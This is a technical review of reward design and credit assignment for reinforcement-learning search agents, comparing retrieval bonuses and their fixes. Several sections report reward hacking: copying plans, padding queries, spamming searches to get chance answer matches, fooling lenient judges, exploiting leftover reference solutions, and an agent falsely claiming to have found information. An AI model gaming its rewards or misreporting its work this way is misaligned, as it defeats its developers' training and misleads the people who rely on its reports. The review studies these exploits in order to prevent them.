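Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained an agent to write a list of sub-questions before its first search and then work through them. For rollouts whose answer had an F1 of zero, they added a format reward and a plan reward, which was the average token F1 between each sub-question and the reasoning meant to address it. By about step 90, the agent was copying the plan word for word into its reasoning, and its training score had fallen from 0.6 to 0.1.

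Qian and colleagues fixed this by giving full credit for any average overlap above 0.25. Copying still earned full credit, but no more than ordinary reasoning on the same sub-question, and training stayed stable.

Liang and colleagues found a similar exploit when they stopped dividing IG-Search's query bonus by the query's length. A 20-token query could then receive five times the bonus of a 4-token query that found the same documents. The agent wrote abnormally long queries and averaged 40.8% exact match, compared with 43.0% with the division and 40.3% with no bonus. The exploit therefore removed most of the bonus's benefit.

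Both repairs change the reward formula instead of trying to detect the exploit. The exploit no longer earns a higher reward than doing the task as intended, so training gives the agent less incentive to find a variation that a detector would miss.

### Matches that happen by chance

A reward based on string matching, such as DeSA's recall reward, can credit a useless search even without copying or padding, because the answer's text can appear in an irrelevant passage. The answer "Pagan", for instance, can appear in an article about religion. HotpotQA also includes yes-or-no questions, and many unrelated passages contain the word "no".

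Suppose each irrelevant passage has a probability $q$ of containing the reference answer, and each search returns three new passages. If the passages are independent, the chance of at least one false match after $n$ searches is

$$1-(1-q)^{3n}$$

The table uses invented values of $q$.

| Reference answer | $q$ | One search | Four searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare name | 0.001 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| A common place name | 0.05 | 14% | 46% |
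| The word "no" | 0.5 | 88% | over 99.9% |

When the answer is a common place name, an agent that sends useless queries can more than triple its expected reward by searching four times instead of once. Repeating a query does not help, because it returns the same passages. The reward therefore encourages the agent to send many different queries, whether or not they relate to the question.

Under GRPO, answers that are common place names could do more harm than yes-or-no answers. If the answer is "no" and every rollout searches several times, nearly all of them earn the reward, so the advantages are close to zero and the model learns little from the question. If the answer is a common place name, only some rollouts match it by luck, and training reinforces those rollouts.

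Published counts of false matches are hard to find, so the size of the problem in real training runs is unclear. Leaving out yes-or-no questions and questions with very common answers would be an easy partial remedy. Comparing the search results with annotated documents, as StepSearch does, is more reliable but requires those annotations.

### Judges swayed by wording

A judge model can reject a passage about religion as an answer to a question about Burma, but its verdict can also depend on wording that has nothing to do with whether an answer is right. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested judges with strings that contained no real answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single opening brace as correct on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B made this kind of error much less often, accepting "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%.

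Even a judge's occasional mistake can matter, because training gives the model many chances to find it. The researchers looked for judges that accept some empty string about 10% of the time. If the model writes such a string in 4% of its responses, they expect about one false reward per training step, or 300 over the run. In an earlier experiment, a model had exploited a deliberately flawed judge at about that scale.

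Judges that grade against a list of criteria have similar weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that raised their scores by praising their own work. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which covers general-purpose agents, training collapsed repeatedly, partly because a judge scored invalid tool calls too leniently. The developers added stricter program checks, shortened the rollouts, and ended any rollout that made a malformed call, giving it a reward of zero. Training then remained stable for the next 100 steps.

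These judges graded answers or general behaviour. A limited search of work from 2026 found no documented case of an agent exploiting a judge that scores retrieved documents. Such a judge may be harder to manipulate, since the agent does not write the documents. But the agent chooses the queries, and on the open web it could learn to favour pages that sound authoritative. If the judge also reads the agent's reasoning, the agent can influence it directly.

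An agent may still learn to game a judge that was checked against human annotators before training. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a judge agreed with annotators on 91% of 67 claims about whether the retrieved evidence was sufficient. But the claims came from only ten rollouts, and the judge may make more mistakes once an agent has trained for hundreds of steps on whatever the judge accepts.

*AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, includes some defences against gaming. It can choose the judge's prompt at random for each call, and it can cap the score at 0.2 when the answer has no words in common with the retrieved text. The cap stops only the crudest cases, because an agent could avoid it by including one shared word.

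### Searches that serve no purpose

A search-count bonus looks even easier to exploit, because it does not depend on what the searches return. The same limited search found no documented exploit of such a bonus on its own. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, name the risk and design their reward to reduce it:

$$R_{\text{effort}}=\min(0.005N,\,0.15)\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tool calls. A completely wrong answer earns no bonus, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls. A fully correct answer earns 0.90 with no calls, while a mostly correct answer earns 0.78 with 30, so the agent cannot raise its reward by giving up accuracy for more calls. It can still raise its reward by adding pointless calls to a correct answer. When every answer in a group is fully correct and well formed, the advantages depend mostly on the number of calls.

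In other experiments, agents searched more than they needed to, but the results do not establish that they were gaming a bonus. *AutoSearch* (2026) rewards search quality and efficiency separately. Without the efficiency reward, its 3B agent averaged more than three searches even on single-fact questions, and its accuracy fell. Removing the small search penalty from *Search-G1* also led to more searches and lower exact-match scores.

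Agents can learn to search without using the results even when they get no bonus for searching. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, trained a version of an agent called DeepResearcher with several retrieval tools and rewards for format and answers only. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. In a separate test, the researchers replaced search results with the word "content". DeepResearcher often wrote that it had found the information and carried on.

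Their remedy requires the agent to say after each search whether the results helped, and to cite the useful ones. The program then replaces some cited documents with irrelevant text and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident that the results helped. A judge also checks whether the cited evidence supports the answer. On HotpotQA, the new agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly according to a judge, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. But the new agent first learned from GPT-5's example rollouts, so the rewards may not account for the whole gain.

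One part of this remedy could teach the agent to trust any passage on the right topic. When the agent says that the results did not help, the program inserts a relevant-sounding but possibly false passage written by a language model. The agent earns a reward for becoming more confident that the results are useful.

### Which repairs held up

The table compares repairs that researchers tested in training.

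| Repair | Where tested | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for format only when the answer is right | QuarkMedSearch | Accuracy and format rose together | No signal when every answer is wrong |
| Penalise copying | SAGE | Nearly all copying stopped, with no gain in retrieval | Changing one word avoids the penalty |
| Penalise missing searches and answers | Search-R1 trained on F1 | Training stabilised and accuracy rose | A pointless search and a guess avoid both penalties |
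| Penalise long answers | MaskSearch | Answers became shorter, but the agent listed candidates | Long lists still fit within the free length |
| Cap the credit for overlap | Plan Before Search | Training stayed stable | Copying still earns full credit |
| Divide the bonus by query length | IG-Search | Accuracy rose by 2.2 points | Chance changes in the model's confidence can still earn a bonus |
| Reward retrieval and answers in separate stages | DeSA | Final accuracy rose | Answering gets worse if the first stage runs too long |

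Giving extra rewards only when the answer is right is the most direct way to stop an agent from collecting rewards for form. This works for format rewards and search-count bonuses, which have little value when the answer is wrong, but less well for retrieval rewards, which are largely meant to distinguish good searches from bad ones when every answer is wrong.

Requiring a correct answer can also make a search penalty safer. *SAAS* (2026) penalises searches only in rollouts with fully correct answers. For questions that need a search, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer in the group. An agent that cannot yet answer a hard question correctly is therefore not penalised for searching more.

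Small penalties and caps worked when they removed the specific advantage the agent was exploiting. MaskSearch's length penalty failed because it penalised padding but barely penalised listing. These repairs also show that a richer reward can still improve results. IG-Search beat its answer-and-notes baseline once the bonus no longer favoured long queries, and the plan reward added 1.7 points on multi-hop questions for the 3B base model.

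Developers also need a measure that the agent is not trained to maximise, such as the answer accuracy that revealed the problem in DeSA's first stage. MaskSearch's padded answers scored much worse with a judge than on recall. When the reward comes from a judge, a different judge or people should do the check.

Reading the highest-scoring rollouts can catch exploits that no one thought to measure. In an early *Maco-RL* run on coding tasks, 12.3% of all rollouts exploited reference solutions left in the environment, but 42.8% of the rewarded ones did. A developer reading one random rewarded rollout would have been more than three times as likely to find the exploit as one reading a random rollout from the full set.

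## Does a retrieval reward raise accuracy, and which actions should get the credit?

A retrieval reward can be hard to game and still not improve the answers. Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus helped little or not at all, while DeSA and StepSearch improved with theirs, but these experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published a more controlled test, in which they varied what counted as progress and which words got credit for it, and kept the rest of the training the same.

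They trained Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, under 13 conditions. Every condition used the same 14,000 questions, the same training budget, GRPO with five rollouts per question, and token F1 as the answer reward.

The researchers built the questions themselves so they would know which passages each one requires. They began with pairs of people, places or things that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and are linked by a relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then joined these relations into chains, as in the Burma question, or into combinations, such as the university that two people both attended. They kept the source passage for each relation, and the agent's corpus contained all of these passages. About five sixths of the questions need more than one step.

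### Three measures of progress

After each search, the program applies one of three measures to everything the agent has retrieved so far.

- Evidence coverage is the share of sub-questions whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved.
- Coverage with prerequisites counts a sub-question only once the agent has also found the evidence for the sub-questions it depends on.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the reference answer, and 0 until then. It needs no annotated passages.

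If $\phi_t$ is the value of the measure after search $t$, the search earns credit only for exceeding the previous best:

$$e_t=\max\Bigl(0,\ \phi_t-\max_{u<t}\phi_u\Bigr)$$

Repeating a query therefore earns nothing. The first search on the Burma question found the king and his father's dynasty but not the link between father and son. The table shows the credit for that search and for an imagined second search that finds the link.

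| Measure | Credit for the first search | Credit for the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Answer match | 1 | 0 |

When the reward requires prerequisite sub-questions to be answered first, the passage about the dynasty gets no credit until the agent has identified whose dynasty it needs. The second search identifies that person, so it gets credit for both sub-questions. Answer match gives the second search no credit, even though the agent could only guess the answer without it.

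### Two places to put the credit

The simpler option adds the credit to the reward of the whole rollout:

$$R_i=\text{F1}_i+0.25\sum_t e_{i,t}$$

GRPO then turns $R_i$ into an advantage as usual and applies it to every word the model wrote. The other option leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage of the words in the query:

$$A_{i,k}=\begin{cases}A_i+0.5\,\dfrac{L_{i,t}}{|Q_{i,t}|}\,\ell_{i,t} & \text{token } k \text{ is in the query of search } t\\[2mm] A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

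Here $A_i$ is the ordinary advantage from the answer reward. The program computes $\ell_{i,t}$ by comparing the credit for search $t$ in rollout $i$ with the credit for search $t$ in the other rollouts on the same question, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. $|Q_{i,t}|$ is the number of tokens in the query, and $L_{i,t}$ is the number in the whole search command, including the code around the query.

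The two options affect the five Burma rollouts from earlier quite differently. Suppose A and B both began with the search above, A then found the family link with a second search, and C and D each searched once for recipes. E broke its tags and never searched. Right answers have an F1 of 1 and wrong answers have an F1 of 0. A search command has 25 tokens, 10 of them in the query. The table gives the advantages computed using evidence coverage.

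| Rollout | Answer | Answer reward only | Bonus on the whole rollout | Per-query credit, first query | Per-query credit, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | +1.10 | +1.29 | +2.18 | +1.10 |
| B | wrong | −0.73 | −0.53 | +0.35 | −0.73 |
| C | wrong | −0.73 | −0.81 | −1.81 | −0.73 |
| D | right | +1.10 | +0.87 | +0.01 | +1.10 |
| E | wrong | −0.73 | −0.81 | no search | −0.73 |

When the bonus applies to the whole rollout, training still discourages B's useful search and encourages D's search for recipes. When each query gets its own credit, training encourages B's search and discourages the wrong answer that followed. It also encourages D's right answer, with almost no effect on D's search for recipes.

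The per-query formula has weaknesses too. Rollout A's second search found the missing link but gets no extra credit, because no other rollout made a second search to compare it with. The total credit for a query also grows with the length of the search command, much like the undivided bonus that led IG-Search's agent to write overlong queries.

### Accuracy with each reward

The table gives average token F1 and exact match over samples from the seven usual test sets, 3,197 questions in all.

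| Training | F1, all questions | F1, multi-hop | F1, single-fact | Exact match, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 51.25 | 46.26 | 56.65 | 39.22 |
| Coverage, whole rollout | 52.64 | 48.40 | 57.22 | 41.19 |
| Coverage with prerequisites, whole rollout | 52.82 | 48.05 | 57.99 | 41.54 |
| Answer match, whole rollout | 52.66 | 48.38 | 57.28 | 41.29 |
| Coverage, per query | 54.34 | 51.07 | 57.88 | 42.63 |
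| Coverage with prerequisites, per query | 52.96 | 49.37 | 56.84 | 41.41 |
| Answer match, per query | 53.51 | 49.33 | 58.03 | 41.82 |

All six retrieval rewards beat the answer reward alone. The best, evidence coverage credited to the query, added 3.09 points overall and 4.81 on multi-hop questions. It raised scores on all seven test sets, and the overall gain stays between 2.6 and 3.5 points if any one of them is left out.

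Huang and colleagues report one score per condition, so the smaller gaps need caution. When Liang and colleagues trained similar agents three times each, the averages had standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8 points, so two single runs could easily differ by a point through chance. The 3.09-point gain is therefore convincing. Per-query credit's 1.70-point lead over whole-rollout credit for coverage is suggestive, but its leads of 0.85 points for answer match and 0.14 for coverage with prerequisites mean little individually.

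The same caution applies to the choice between the two kinds of coverage. Huang and colleagues conclude that prerequisites help when the bonus goes to the whole rollout and hurt when the credit goes to the query. But of the 7,680 training rollouts they checked, the two measures differed at any point in only 310 (4%). One unusual rollout can change the credit for its whole group, so the effect may be somewhat larger than 4% suggests. Still, much of the 1.38-point gap between the two per-query versions could be noise.

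Rewarding each query by answer match achieved almost three quarters of the largest gain. It requires no annotated passages, so a developer could use it with an ordinary set of questions and answers.

### Shuffled credit and tied answers

The comparison between whole-rollout and per-query credit is flawed because the two formulas may also differ in how strongly they affect the update. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a test that kept the amount of credit fixed. They shuffled the per-query credits among rollouts on the same question, so B's useful search might receive the credit that belonged to C's recipes.

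Shuffling lowered average F1 from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which is below the score with the answer reward alone. A random shuffle leaves one item in place on average, so some credit still reached the right search. The benefit therefore depends largely on matching credit to the search that earned it. This test doesn't show that concentrating credit on the query is better than spreading it over the rollout, because shuffled credit often goes to the wrong search.

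Four more conditions, two for coverage and two for answer match, tested the common argument that retrieval rewards help most when every answer in a group earns the same score. F1 was 52.07 with coverage credit only in those tied groups and 54.02 with it only in the other groups, nearly as high as with credit in all groups. Answer-match credit gave an F1 of 51.32 when limited to tied groups and 52.07 when limited to the others.

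The likely reason is that rollouts with tied answer scores often find the same evidence. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 332 had tied answer scores, and coverage with prerequisites differed between rollouts in only 63 of them. Among the 183 groups in which every answer scored zero, coverage differed in 35. A retrieval reward can help the model learn from a group of failed rollouts only if some searched better than others.

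### More evidence, but no better use of it

The researchers also checked what the agents retrieved, using 1,200 questions built in the same way as the training questions.

| | Answer reward only | Coverage, per query |
|---|---|---|
| Mean evidence coverage (%) | 27.51 | 31.97 |
| Questions with no evidence found | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with all evidence found | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

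Coverage rose with hardly any extra searching, so the new queries were better, at least at finding the annotated passages. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers had about the same F1, which suggests that the improvement came from better searching. This evidence is fairly weak, because the agents reached each level of coverage on different questions. Zhao and colleagues' answer-only agent, by contrast, became more accurate while writing queries with lower recall.

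The check is also easy because it measures the same quantity that training rewarded, and because only 693 of the 1,200 questions depended entirely on evidence absent from the training questions. Even after training, the agent found nothing useful for 46% of them.

One pair of rollouts shows that coverage can rise after an agent has already found the answer. The question asks where a certain film historian has taught since 1966. The agent trained on coverage found a passage on its first search that identified the historian, Robert Rosenstone, and named the California Institute of Technology. It searched again and retrieved the annotated passage about his career, which raised its coverage from one half to 1. The answer-only agent found the same identifying passage on its third search and stopped. Both answered correctly. The passage about his career is useful for confirming the answer, but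 retrieving it is a waste for someone who pays for each search.

All these results come from one model size and one retriever. Huang and colleagues also consulted the seven test sets while developing the method, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

### When a bonus changes the best policy

Older theory explains when a bonus for progress is safe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point and collect the reward on each lap.

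Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. A move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then earns

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, is the discount on later rewards. Riding away from the goal now costs what riding towards it earned. Over an attempt with $T$ moves, all the intermediate terms cancel:

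$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF_t=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which behaviour is best. The end potential $\Phi(s_T)$ can, because a search agent stops after a few turns. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this end term vanishes if the task goes on forever with a discount below 1.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample in which an agent can finish in one of two places. The first has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent gets a total of 1,000 in the first place and 110 in the second, so the bonus steers it toward the place with the lower real reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, so the agent loses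 its accumulated bonus on the last move.

Evidence coverage works as a potential. It starts at zero and never falls, so each search's credit equals the rise in potential, and the credits add up to the final coverage. The agent keeps this sum when it answers, so Huang and colleagues' whole-rollout bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose one way of searching gives an average F1 of 0.60 with 40% coverage, and another gives 0.55 with 80%. If the bonuses are 0.10 and 0.20, the total rewards are 0.70 and 0.75, and training favours the less accurate way of searching. In DeSA's first stage, an extreme case, final recall was the entire reward, and the agent became worse at answering.

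Grześ's remedy would subtract the accumulated bonus at the end, making every rollout's total equal its F1 again. Plain GRPO uses only the total, so the bonus would have no effect. A bonus that can't change the best policy can help only if the training method credits actions separately, as PPO does. *PiCA* (2026) credits search agents' actions separately, using potential-based step rewards tied to the probability of success given the rollout so far.

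The theorem also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns or how good it is when training stops. F1 rose under all three whole-rollout bonuses, so if they pulled the agent towards coverage at the expense of accuracy, the harm was smaller than the benefit. The theorem doesn't apply to the per-query credit, because that credit changes the advantage directly and depends on what the other rollouts found, so its safety has to be tested by experiment.

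### Rescaling the answer signal

Three other methods from 2026 are more cautious and use evidence only to scale the answer's advantage up or down at particular steps. A useful search in a failed rollout can therefore be discouraged less, but not encouraged.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, trained agents that cite web pages in their answers. Each training question comes with a list of hidden entities and relations that the agent has to find. After a rollout, GPT-5.1 checks which cited pages support which items. Each supported item is worth 0.03, and this credit goes to the step that first turned up the page, up to 0.10 per step. If $c_t$ is the credit for step $t$, the new advantage is

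$$\tilde A_t=A\,\bigl(1+\operatorname{sign}(A)\,c_t\bigr)$$

In Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, the score is called GDCR, for graph-distance contribution reward. It uses a graph of the entities that connect the question to the answer. An entity $d$ links away from the answer is worth $2^{-d}$ when it first appears in the search results, and the same again when the agent first mentions it in its reasoning. The program standardises the scores within each rollout, limits them to between −1 and 1, and computes

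$$A_t=A+0.5\,|A|\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the resulting score for step $t$.

The Burma searches show a gap in this measure. The first search returns passages that name the Pagan dynasty, Narathu and Naratheinkha, which score 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The second search finds that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father, but it gets no retrieval reward because all the entities have already appeared. STAMP checks relations as well as entities, so it can credit the second search.

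*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model instead of a graph. In this method, CW-GRPO, the judge marks whether each search found new, relevant evidence and whether the reasoning was sound. In a successful rollout, the searches that pass both tests share all the credit. If two of three searches pass, each of the two gets 1.5 times the ordinary advantage and the third gets none. In a failed rollout, every search gets the same advantage, because the failure may be due to a document missing from the corpus rather than a bad query.

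The table applies the methods to the first queries of B and D, assuming that B's answer cites its pages and earns a STAMP credit of 0.06, and that B's search scores higher than its final step under GDCR.

| Method | B: useful search, wrong answer | D: recipe search, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | −0.73 | +1.10 |
| STAMP | −0.69 | +1.10 |
| GDCR | −0.37 | +1.10 |
| CW-GRPO | −0.73 | +1.10 |
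| Huang and colleagues, coverage per query | +0.35 | +0.01 |

None of the three rescaling methods weakens the push towards D's recipes, because D has only one search and no evidence, so there is no better step to move its credit to. When every answer in a group earns the same score, the advantage is zero and rescaling it changes nothing.

In return, these methods are harder to game. An agent can't earn a positive advantage by collecting evidence and then answering wrongly, and a judge's mistake can change the size of an update but not its direction. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that ignoring tied groups gives up little of the gain, since their agent got most of its gain from the other groups.

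The next table compares STAMP with GRPO rewarded for answers alone, and GDCR with GRPO rewarded for answers with a format penalty. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the test sets contain difficult questions for agents that search the live web.

| Method and model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP, 30B | 18.9 → 20.9 | 30.8 → 36.3 | 70.0 → 73.0 | not tested |
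| GDCR, 8B | 4.3 → 4.9 | 19.7 → 22.2 | 20.0 → 22.0 | 51.5 → 52.4 |
| GDCR, 30B | 14.9 → 42.8 | 33.2 → 45.7 | 67.0 → 75.0 | 62.1 → 70.9 |

CW-GRPO raised exact match from 29.88% to 31.38% for an 8B model and from 21.00% to 22.31% for a 1.7B one. The test set has 400 questions that a much larger model had answered wrongly, with four attempts at each.

Every comparison favours the new method, but most of the gains are small and the ablations suggest that chance plays a large part. STAMP turns into plain GRPO as its credit per item shrinks towards zero, so a credit of 0.01 should score between GRPO and the full version. But it scored below GRPO on all three test sets, with 17.8% on BrowseComp and 29.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. CW-GRPO also fell below GRPO when Wang and colleagues removed either of the judge's two marks, as did the 8B GDCR agent on both BrowseComp sets with either half of its score removed.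 The simpler explanation is that scores vary between runs by about as much as the reported gains, though each method may instead need all its parts at exactly the right strength.

GDCR's gain at 30B is too large for that explanation. BrowseComp accuracy almost tripled, while the 8B model gained 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues ran their ablations on the 8B model, so it's unclear which part of the method produced the 30B gain. The 8B tests also show that the method needs accurate graphs. With 10% of the nodes deleted, the agent scored 19.4% on BrowseComp-ZH, slightly below GRPO.

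*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) divides the advantage according to the function of each part of the rollout, and *CREDO* (2026) divides it according to how much each stage's evidence overlaps with the answer. Both leave the reward unchanged.

### Why the studies disagree

Jin and colleagues concluded that retrieval rewards are unnecessary, but Huang and colleagues found that they help. The table lists the main differences between the two experiments.

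| | Jin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the bonus applies | Wrong answers only | Right and wrong answers |
| What counts as evidence | The answer string | Annotated passages, or the answer string |
| Where the credit goes | The whole rollout | The whole rollout, or the query |
| Corpus | 2018 Wikipedia, with some evidence missing | 2019 Wikipedia, with all the evidence for the training questions |
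| Models | Qwen2.5 base, 3B and 7B | Qwen3 instruction-tuned, 4B |
| Answer reward | Exact match and format | Token F1 |
| Change in exact match (points) | −4.9 to +0.3 | +2.0 to +3.4 |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Jin and colleagues' two worst results came from PPO. With GRPO, the algorithm Huang and colleagues used, the bonus changed exact match by at most one point. That leaves a gap of two or three points to explain.

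How evidence is defined and where credit is placed can't be the whole explanation. In one condition, Huang and colleagues rewarded the whole rollout for retrieving the answer string, as Jin and colleagues did, and exact match still rose by 2.1 points. The corpus and the model family may also matter less than they seem to. The single-stage variant of DeSA used the same string-match reward with a Qwen2.5 model and the 2018 corpus, and it gained 1.4 points.

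Both of those bonuses applied to right and wrong answers, whereas Jin and colleagues gave theirs only to wrong answers. This is the most likely reason for the different results, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole drop under PPO. Their use of base models may also have contributed, since IGPO's reward worked much less well with a Qwen2.5 base model than with Qwen3-8B.

Rewarding the whole rollout has had mixed results elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested two such rewards as baselines for STAMP. Pooled over the three test sets, the agent scored 24.1% when the reward was correctness alone, 20.9% when it was the share of target entities found, and 23.6% when it combined correctness with a citation score. Rewarding individual queries has worked better so far. IG-Search, which measures evidence by the model's own probabilities, scored 1.6 points higher than the best whole-rollout method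 it was compared with.

None of these studies isolates the effect of when the bonus applies. A direct test would train Huang and colleagues' model twice, applying the answer-match bonus to all answers in one run and only to wrong answers in the other.
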